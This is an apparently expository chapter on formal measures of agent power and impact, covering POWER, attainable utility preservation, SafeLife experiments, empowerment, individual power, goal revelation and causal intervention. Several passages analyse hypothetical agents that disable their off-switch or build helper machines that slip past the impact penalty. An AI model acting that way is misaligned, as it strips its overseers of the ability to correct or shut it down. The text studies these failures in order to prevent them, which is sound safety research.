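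The measure depends on the choice of goals. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only goal under consideration is to be in one particular state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if it is a dead end. They deal with this by comparing two states under every way of reassigning the points among the states. If one state offers a copy of the other's options and more besides, it has at least as much POWER for at least half of these reassignments. (They use the same method to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek POWER.)

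POWER also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. A room treated as one end state gives a POWER of 0.5, but the same room divided into ten floor tiles gives 0.91 if each tile has its own independent points. Few people care which tile a robot ends up on. POWER therefore measures useful ability only as far as the distribution of goals resembles the goals someone might actually have.

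### Penalising changes in ability

Designers often give an agent the wrong reward function and correct it after seeing what the agent does. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment it needs for the right goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose that the agent preserve its ability to pursue other goals while it works on the one it was given. They hope this also preserves its ability to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has specified it.

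The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i if the agent first takes action a in state s and then does its best for that goal, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the reward R(s, a) by

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

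Suppose a crate blocks a robot's way, and two auxiliary goals have attainable utilities of 4 and 6 if the robot waits. Pushing the crate aside changes them to 3.8 and 6.1, so the differences add up to 0.3. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, changes them to 1 and 5, for a total of 4. Dividing these totals by 10 and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives penalties of about 0.02 and 0.27. If reaching the other side is worth 1 point, the robot will still go there, but it has a reason to take a slightly longer route that leaves the crate free.

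Dividing by the total attainable utility keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by a thousand. It also gives λ an upper limit in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. Ending the task reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty is exactly λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful.

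The comparison with doing nothing is a choice of *baseline*. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with the state that would now exist if the agent had never acted can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is about to drop it. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

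Turner and colleagues penalise increases in the agent's ability as well as decreases, so that its designers remain able to correct it. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve nearly any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

A single-step comparison can still miss most of such a change. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent can still disable the switch a step later. With γ = 0.996, the goal's attainable utility is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits, so the difference is only 1. The planning version of AUP instead simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running if it disabled the switch and off if it did nothing,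 so the difference is close to 250.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, which are small worlds of square cells. In each of them an agent could have one particular side effect:

- In *Options*, it could push a crate into a corner for good.
- In *Damage*, it could bump into a person pacing back and forth.
- In *Correction*, it could disable its off-switch.
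- In *Offset*, it could rescue a vase and then put it back in danger.
- In *Interference*, it could stop a pallet that was on its way to a person.

None of the reward functions included these side effects. An episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the standard setup had 30 random auxiliary goals. The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, except for the one without a penalty, which learned by trial and error.

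| Agent | Baseline | What it penalised | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Doing nothing at this step | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP variant | Starting state | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
| AUP variant | Never having acted | Gains and losses | Offset |
| AUP variant | Doing nothing at this step | Losses only | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses only | Correction, Offset |
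| No penalty | None | Nothing | Options, Damage, Correction |

*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Turner and colleagues treat it as a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state. It failed two of the five tests because of its baseline and because it counts only losses, and they expect it would pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains. They also mention that Krakovna and colleagues got it to pass *Offset* by removing the discounting. So the experiment supports AUP's choice of baseline and its penalty on gains, but gives no evidence that preserving abilities is better than preserving reachable states. AUP's advantage may be that it needs less computation, since it learns only one value function for each auxiliary goal, while relative reachability needs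 a figure for every pair of states.

A model-free version of AUP passed every test except *Correction*, where it could compare only single steps. In *Options*, it needed as few as five random goals to leave the crate alone. Turner and colleagues conclude that the attainable utilities of different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. If they were unrelated, a designer would need a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. The discount factor γ also mattered. When γ was low, the auxiliary goals depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, and even moving incurred a large penalty.

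### Tests in SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

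In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward didn't depend on the green cells. They measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

The agent had a single auxiliary goal, because random reward functions over billions of states would have been too hard to learn. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the attainable utility of this goal and the last 3.9 million learning the actual task, with a penalty that slowly increased. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

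| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. On three of the four tasks it didn't, although this is little evidence about agents that already perform as well as possible. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning of the main task. In that case, part of the benefit did not come from preserving abilities.

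A simpler method penalised every cell that differed from its starting state. It earned less reward than AUP in all three tasks without random new cells, but it had fewer side effects than AUP in two of them and also did well in the first task. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing. Its good results on side effects are unsurprising, because in a world that otherwise stays still, the experiment measured something close to change from the starting state.

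The size of AUP's effect is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings produced just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the table. The results appear to have depended heavily on which worlds the computer generated. The main comparison also tested agents in the worlds they had trained in. When every episode took place in a new world, side effects tended to increase, though even the worst AUP settings produced fewer than PPO.

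In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, one goal worked well and four or eight unexpectedly did worse. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. They did find that auxiliary goals based on a more detailed compression were harder to learn, so poorly learned values may be part of the reason.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) later also used SafeLife to test a method for avoiding side effects, because earlier methods had mostly been limited to simple gridworlds. In his dissertation, Turner recast the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its real goal only after a delay. The agent does best by maximising its expected performance over all the goals it might receive, which gives it a reason to preserve abilities even without a penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026)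 keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace attainable utilities with arbitrary scores, for example from smaller AI models. They note that the original method requires the designer to compute optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

### Objections to preserving attainable utility

AUP treats doing nothing as safe even when it isn't. A car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. AUP would penalise the driver for steering, because steering preserves abilities that the crash would destroy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no action equivalent to doing nothing. A designer could choose another default, such as staying in lane and slowing down, but that requires knowing what is safe in each situation, and AUP was meant to need little of that knowledge.

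A more difficult problem arises if the agent can build a helper. Suppose it can build, in one step, a machine that then earns a point per step for some auxiliary goal. The penalty for building it is small, because attainable utility assumes that the agent will do its best for the goal from now on, and so already includes everything the agent could build later. With γ = 0.996, attainable utility is 249 if the agent builds the machine now and 248 if it first waits a step, so the penalty reflects only the one-step delay and not the gain in ability. Imagining several steps of inaction, which helped with the off-switch, does not help here because the agent can still build the machine afterwards.

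The agent could also build a machine that pursues the main goal and ignores the agent's orders. If the machine leaves the agent's abilities as they were, the agent receives almost no penalty, whatever the machine does to everyone else. Turner's underlying idea is that the agent gets its reward minus a penalty for any change in its power. Unlike the formula, this idea would rule out the machine if it counted the machine's power as the agent's own. Turner grants that a gap remains between the idea and a working method. To close it, a formula would have to compare what the agent can do now with what it could do before acquiring anything, and define which machines count as part of the agent. The formulas in the 2019 and 2020 papers do neither.

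It is also unclear whether preserving an agent's abilities preserves anyone else's. A robot that doesn't breathe can leave the gas on without losing any of its own abilities. Random auxiliary goals can still reflect the harm if they assign different points to a room with living people and a room with dead ones, because once the gas has killed the people, the robot can no longer reach the first kind of room. The gridworld goals made this distinction automatically, since they assigned random points to every state and each state included whether the person was still there. A goal based on a compressed camera image might not distinguish the two rooms. Turner and colleagues concede that distant effects of the agent's actions may not show up in its auxiliary values.

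Turner answers that an agent usually has to gain a great deal of power before it can cause catastrophic harm to people, so an agent that gains none is unlikely to cause it. This is a conjecture, and it would cover large disasters better than small ones, since leaving the gas on takes very little power. Turner accepts the drawback that an agent that cannot gain power also cannot do good that requires power, such as protecting people from a more dangerous machine.

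To avoid everyday harms, Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals related to the task. A factory could first train its robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use the values it has learned as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. The robot would then incur a penalty for anything that made vases harder to handle or the floor harder to clean. This requires some of the listing that the method was meant to avoid, although a list of abilities worth keeping is much shorter than a list of all the ways to ruin them.

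## Empowerment and counts of attainable goals

Attainable utility describes an agent's ability relative to particular goals, and an average such as POWER depends on which goals are included. Empowerment is defined without reference to goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could change what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because they value being prepared. Empowerment is an attempt to measure this preparedness in bits.

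### Actions as a channel

In information theory, a *channel* is anything that turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, such as a crackling telephone line. Its *capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can produce. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the input and its later observations as the output:

E(s) = max I(A; S′),

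where A is the action taken in state s, S′ is what the agent observes afterwards, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions over actions. For a longer horizon, A stands for a whole sequence of actions and S′ for the observation at the end. Some versions use the state of the world in place of the observation.

Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same distribution of observations. It is highest if no two actions can ever lead to the same observation. The distribution over actions that maximizes the mutual information between actions and observations is used only to calculate empowerment, and the agent never has to follow it.

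In a deterministic world, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) repeats this result for states instead of observations. Suppose an agent on a large open floor of square tiles can step north, south, east or west or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but these end on only 61 different tiles, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.9 bits. In a corner it can reach only 21 tiles, so its empowerment is 4.4 bits.

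Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare this preference for open positions to a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty in the middle of the goal. They also computed empowerment over three steps for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It was high in the centre and low in the corners, but it rose near a waiting passenger, where the taxi had another way to change its world. This happened even though nobody had specified that the taxi's job was to carry passengers. Salge and colleagues point out, however, that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state has low empowerment.

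### Why the measure uses capacity

Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If it chose among them uniformly at random, it would nearly always produce the common outcome, and the mutual information between action and outcome would be only 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose freely between the two outcomes. If it takes the last action half the time and one of the other 99 the rest of the time, both outcomes are equally likely, and the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This is the most that two outcomes allow, so the empowerment is 1 bit. Jung and colleagues use this case to show that empowerment takes a maximum over action distributions because the mutual information under uniform random choice depends on how many duplicate actions the agent has.

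In general, the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, finds the best distribution:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Average over the actions to get the overall probability p(s′) of each outcome.
3. For each action a, compute d = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], where the sum runs over the outcomes. This measures how much the action's results differ from the overall mix.
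4. Multiply each action's probability by 2ᵈ, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d, weighted by the current probabilities, stops changing. This average is the empowerment.

With the 100 actions, the rare outcome starts with a probability of 1/100. The action that produces it has d = log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, while each of the others has log₂ (100/99), or 0.014 bits. Step 4 multiplies the probability of that action by 100 and the probability of each of the others by 100/99. After rescaling, the action that produces the rare outcome has probability 1/2 and the other 99 have 1/198 each. Every action now has d = 1 bit, so the algorithm has found the answer in one round.

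When chance affects the outcomes, the algorithm usually needs more rounds. With the footpath closed, the shopping robot can stay in, take transport and buy three apples, or take transport and buy six. If it chooses uniformly among these plans, the average of d is 0.823 bits and the largest value is 0.848. The capacity always lies between these, so the first round already bounds it on both sides. The algorithm converges to 0.824 bits, with a probability of 0.348 for staying in and 0.326 for each of the other plans. Before the footpath closed, the robot could choose freely among three outcomes, so its empowerment was log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

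A longer horizon doesn't always increase empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, empowerment corresponds to 1.71 distinguishable outcomes after one step, 2.17 after two and 2.02 after five, because more and more action sequences end in the trap. Longer horizons also make empowerment harder to compute, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. In larger worlds, researchers have to approximate it.

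### What the agent can observe

Suppose an agent can place a pointer anywhere along a metre rule. If it can read the position to the nearest centimetre, it can distinguish about 100 outcomes, which gives it 6.6 bits of empowerment. If it can read to the nearest millimetre, it has 10 bits. The finer reading doesn't help someone who only wants the pointer in the left half. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment can become infinite when precision is perfect and there is no noise. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to their simulations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also includes a sensor in the definition, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. The designer then has to decide which parts matter, which brings back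 some of the judgement that leaving out goals was supposed to avoid.

The figure also depends on what the agent knows before it acts. Salge and colleagues distinguish the average empowerment over the actual states from the empowerment of an agent that cannot tell which state it is in. For the coin under the cup, the average is 1 bit, but the empowerment of an agent that cannot tell the state is zero. Anyone who computes empowerment from full knowledge of the world can therefore credit the agent with a choice it cannot make.

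Empowerment also does not depend on how well the agent chooses its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats it as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment, which a particular controller may fail to use. A robot therefore has the same empowerment whether its planner is poor or perfect.

### Individual power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals. They want a measure that an AI system could use to preserve and increase people's power without knowing what those people want. Their measure, *individual power*, depends on how likely a person would be to attain each of many possible goals if she pursued it.

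A goal here is a set of states. "Come home with some apples", for example, is the set that contains the end of the day with three apples and the end of the day with six. The *capability* C(s, g) of attaining goal g from state s is 1 if s already belongs to g, and 0 if the episode has ended outside g. Otherwise,

C(s, g) = γ × Σ P(s′ | s, g) × C(s′, g),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ is a discount factor. This makes C the discounted probability of reaching the goal.

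The probabilities P(s′ | s, g) depend on how the person would behave while pursuing g. Attainable utility assumes the best possible policy, whereas capability uses a model of the person's own policy, including its mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an earlier design that mixes two kinds of behaviour. The person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses deliberately but imperfectly, taking each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is how well she expects the action to serve her goal and β is her degree of rationality. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best action more reliably.

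Axioms support the formula for C but don't fully determine it. Heitzig and Potham require that:

- capability depends only on the probabilities of the possible sequences of states;
- it is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal;
- it is 1 if the goal already holds and below 1 otherwise;
- before the goal holds, it depends only on how likely each level of capability is at the next step;
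- this dependence is continuous, and better prospects always mean higher capability;
- when two situations lead to the same next state with the same probability, the capability in that next state does not affect which of the two situations ranks higher.

These conditions also allow a formula that transforms the capabilities before averaging them and transforms the result again afterwards. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest formula for pragmatic reasons.

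To combine the capabilities into one number, they add further axioms, which narrow down the formula in stages.

| Requirement | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability and rises continuously with each capability. Unattainable goals add nothing, and goals with equal capability in two states don't affect which state ranks higher. | Power is an increasing function of a sum Σ f(C) over the goals |
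| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f is strictly convex |
| Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor leaves the ranking of states unchanged | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
| If a person faces two unrelated situations and each of her goals combines one goal from each, her powers in the two add up | The outer function is a logarithm |

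With bits as the unit, the result is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The logarithm appears because the probability of attaining two unrelated goals is the product of their probabilities. The sum over all pairs of goals is therefore the product of the two separate sums, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ determines how much reliability counts. Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, she can attain any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. The sum is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, so she has 0 bits. With ζ = 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases.

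The axioms contain value judgements. They count all goals equally and favour reliability, so raising someone's chance of getting a hat she wants from 90% to 100% counts as a gain even if it takes away her last 10% chance of a meal. Someone also has to supply the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham note that a convenient but inaccurate set of goals or model of the world could lead to wishful thinking.

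We can compare empowerment and individual power in the shopping world by taking zero, three and six apples as the three goals and leaving out the discount. In the last column, the footpath is open, but the shopper carries out her intended plan with probability 0.8 and each of the other two by mistake with probability 0.1.

| Measure, in bits | Path open | Path closed | Path open, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
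| Empowerment | 1.58 | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is never below empowerment for a fully rational person who makes a single choice and whose goals are the individual outcomes. The last column shows that this fails once people make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power but not empowerment.

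Mistakes can even reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options and is 20 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any other given option. She gets what she wants 53% of the time with 19 options but only 17% of the time with 100. Going from 19 options to 100 raises her empowerment from 4.2 to 6.6 bits but lowers her individual power, with ζ = 2, from 2.4 to 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, but Heitzig and Potham show that individual power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 here.

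### From attainment to influence

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third. Suppose a person has one of N goals, and an observer who considers them equally likely watches what happens. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states, or how much the observer can expect to learn about the goal. It lies between 0 and log₂ N bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

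B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment,

where B is a figure computed from individual power. Empowerment here covers the whole sequence of states, and each action may depend on what has happened so far.

To obtain B, they assume that no sequence of states fulfils two goals. The observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true, and this guess is right whenever the person succeeds. Raising a probability to a power of 1 or more never increases it, so the average chance of success is at least 2ᴵ/N, where I is individual power. The guess is therefore wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N. An observer who is rarely wrong cannot have much uncertainty left, and *Fano's inequality* makes this exact:

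B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The term h(e) allows for uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, and the last term for uncertainty about which other goal is the right one. If e is no better than the error rate of random guessing, B is zero.

Revelation cannot exceed *directed information* because the person's goal affects the world only through her actions. Directed information is the sum, over all time steps, of how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next state, given the earlier states. Ordinary mutual information between actions and states is unsuitable because it also includes the world's effect on a person who reacts to what she sees.

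The last inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

For a perfectly rational shopper with the footpath closed and ζ = 1, B is 0.60 bits, revelation and directed information are both 0.823, and empowerment is 0.824. Revelation equals directed information here because the shopper follows a fixed plan for each goal. Random behaviour unrelated to her goal could increase directed information without revealing anything about the goal.

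Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude to do the derivations and write the code, and they had Google's Gemini and other instances of Claude look for errors. The inequalities rest on standard results in information theory, and readers can check the examples below by hand.

### Influence that attains nothing

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person in a hall with four rooms. She has three steps to act and four possible goals, each to enter a different room first. A robot decides which controls work. In one arrangement, the doors stay shut, but the person can operate a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or wait, so she has eight distinguishable choices per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories. Her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, but she cannot enter any room.

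In the other arrangement, the doors work but the switches don't. The person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter any. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. She can attain each of the four goals with certainty.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 9 bits | 0 | None |
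| Doors work | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. The switch board's advantage grows without limit with the number of switches or steps. Counting only final states still favours the switches, because the person can leave the board in 64 different positions (6 bits) but can end up in only five different places when the doors work (2.3 bits).

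The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the ways a world can vary. Someone who wants a clean room doesn't care where each particle of dust lies. A sensor that ignored the switches would fix the problem in this example, but choosing that sensor requires knowing that the switches don't matter.

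High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person wants one of two things and presses the matching button. The machine delivers what she asked for with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the same error whichever button she pressed. An observer learns her goal unless the error appears, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, and she keeps pressing the same buttons. The observer, who knows about the swap, still learns her goal nine times out of ten, but the person never gets what she wants. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

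With the doors shut, the person cannot get into a room, whatever she learns. On the switch board, by contrast, swapping the wires leaves her achievable range unchanged, and if she discovers the swap she can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time. Individual power is minus infinity in both cases, so it does not distinguish a goal that the person cannot reach from one that she merely pursues in the wrong way.

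Real goals often overlap, as when one trip to the market satisfies both a wish for fruit and a wish for apples. For these cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a different lower bound on revelation, based on how much a person's rate of success differs from chance. Suppose there are four goals and a sequence of events fulfils one of them on average. A person whose goal played no part in what happened would succeed 25% of the time. If people succeed 90% of the time, revelation is at least 1.37 of the possible 2 bits. If they never succeed, it is still at least 0.42 bits, because the observer can rule out any goal that came true. Operators of an AI system could estimate this bound from records of its use if the records include each person's goal.

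### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in less contrived settings, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the agent made one choice among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was also a goal, and the agent always picked the action most likely to attain its goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and B 0.274.

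The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest B in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest B ranked at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. In this kind of environment, then, a state with high empowerment is usually also a good state for attaining goals.

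However, the design of the simulation favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the useless switches, and no interface was scrambled. Even so, the rankings by empowerment and revelation agreed less as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The results don't show how often real environments resemble the switch board, where the ranking by empowerment was exactly backwards.

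High influence therefore does not establish that any given goal is attainable. Individual power doesn't establish this either, even though it is calculated entirely from probabilities of success. A person who can attain three of four goals with certainty has 1.58 bits of individual power, regardless of which goal is unattainable. With ζ = 2, a score of 0 bits could mean one certain goal and three impossible ones, or four goals that each have a 50% chance of success. To know whether it can attain a particular goal, an agent needs the probability of success for that goal. Calculating individual power involves adding up terms based on this probability for every goal on the list, while calculating empowerment doesn't use these probabilities at all.

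## Predicting how the environment responds to intervention

To estimate its chance of attaining a goal, an agent has to predict what will happen if it acts. Often it has only records of what happened when others acted, or when it acted itself for reasons the records leave out. An agent that relies on such records can badly misjudge what an action achieves.

### Observing an action and taking it

Suppose demand for apples is high in half of all weeks. Shops can tell when it is high, and they advertise in 80% of those weeks but in only 20% of low-demand weeks. They sell out in 90% of high-demand weeks and 30% of low-demand weeks, whether or not they advertise. Over 100 typical weeks, these rates give the following counts.

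| Demand | Weeks with advertising | Sell-outs in them | Weeks without | Sell-outs in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Low | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 39 (78%) | 50 | 21 (42%) |

A shop sells out in 1/2 × 90% + 1/2 × 30% = 60% of weeks whether it advertises every week or never. A newcomer who sees only the totals might wrongly conclude that advertising raises the chance of selling out from 42% to 78%.

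A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, arrows run from demand to both advertising and selling out, with none between advertising and selling out. Demand is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, so they rise and fall together even though neither affects the other.

The *do-operator*, do(X = x), stands for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x, whatever would otherwise have determined it. To see what it changes, write D for demand, A for advertising and S for selling out. The graph lets us split their joint probability into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

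P(D, A, S) = P(D) × P(A | D) × P(S | D).

A shop that decides to advertise every week replaces the habit described by P(A | D), so that factor drops out and the other two stay as they were. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, call a graph of this kind causal if the same rule gives the right answer for every possible intervention. For advertising, the two calculations are

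P(S | A) = Σ P(D | A) × P(S | D) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

P(S | do(A)) = Σ P(D) × P(S | D) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60,

where the sums run over high and low demand. They differ only in the weights on demand. Seeing an advertisement is evidence that demand is high, but placing one doesn't make it high.

The goal "sell out in 75% of weeks" therefore looks feasible from the totals but is out of reach. Every advertising policy gives 60%, including one that follows demand. In the records, the mutual information between advertising and selling out is 0.10 bits, while the shop's empowerment over selling out is zero. (The 0.10 bits cannot exceed the 0.28 bits that advertising carries about demand, and a similar bound limits how far an agent can steer.)

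Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose advertising adds 20 percentage points to the chance of selling out, raising it from 70% to 90% when demand is high and from 30% to 50% when it is low. But this time shops advertise mainly when demand is low, in 20% of high-demand weeks and 80% of low-demand weeks. They then sell out in 58% of the weeks with advertising and 62% of the weeks without. A shop that relied on these totals would stop advertising, even though it would sell out in 70% of weeks if it always advertised and 50% if it never did.

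If the records include demand, the newcomer can compare weeks with the same demand and average the results, weighted by the true shares of high-demand and low-demand weeks. Otherwise it can toss a coin each week to decide whether to advertise, which removes the arrow from demand to advertising. Without a record of demand or an experiment, it cannot determine the effect of advertising, because the totals would be the same if advertising really did raise sell-outs from 42% to 78%. Richens and Everitt cite a general theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

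The transition probabilities in a Markov decision process have to be probabilities under intervention. An agent that tries actions and counts the outcomes can estimate these probabilities correctly as long as the state includes everything that influenced both its choices and the results. If the state omits such a cause, the agent can draw wrong conclusions even from its own records.

### Environments that contain other agents

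The calculation for do(A) assumes that everything except the shop's own habit works as before. Demand for apples may well stay the same when one shop changes its advertising, but a rival shop may respond.

The simplest example of such a response is the game of *matching pennies*. Anna and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Anna wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Anna can match either of Ben's choices, but no single choice of hers matches both.

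*Effectivity functions*, which Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1982 in the theory of voting, make this difference exact. An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each agent or group of agents can bring about. A set is on Anna's *alpha* list if she has one choice that leads to an outcome in the set whatever Ben does. It is on her *beta* list if, for each choice of Ben's, she has some choice that leads to an outcome in the set. Anything she can guarantee is on both lists, but "the coins match" is only on her beta list.

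With random choices, we can replace these yes-or-no lists by probabilities. For a goal G, let π be the agent's policy and σ the policy of everyone else. The agent can then ask about:

- its guarantee, the largest probability it can secure whatever the others do, or max over π of the minimum over σ of P(G | π, σ);
- its best chance against a particular fixed response σ, or max over π of P(G | π, σ);
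- its result after adaptation, P(G | π, r(π)), where r(π) is how the others end up behaving once they have adjusted to π.

Suppose Ben has so far played heads 70% of the time. Anna's chances of winning are as follows.

| Anna's policy | Ben keeps playing heads 70% of the time | Ben always plays tails | Ben learns her policy and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Always tails | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
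| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Anna relies on Ben's record, she will accept the goal of winning 70% of the time and play heads. Once he notices, she wins nothing, less than the 50% she could have guaranteed. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best chance of winning a player can guarantee equals the lowest chance the opponent can hold them to, even if the player knows the odds of the opponent's random choice. In matching pennies, both are 50%, so Anna can win more often than that only while Ben plays badly.

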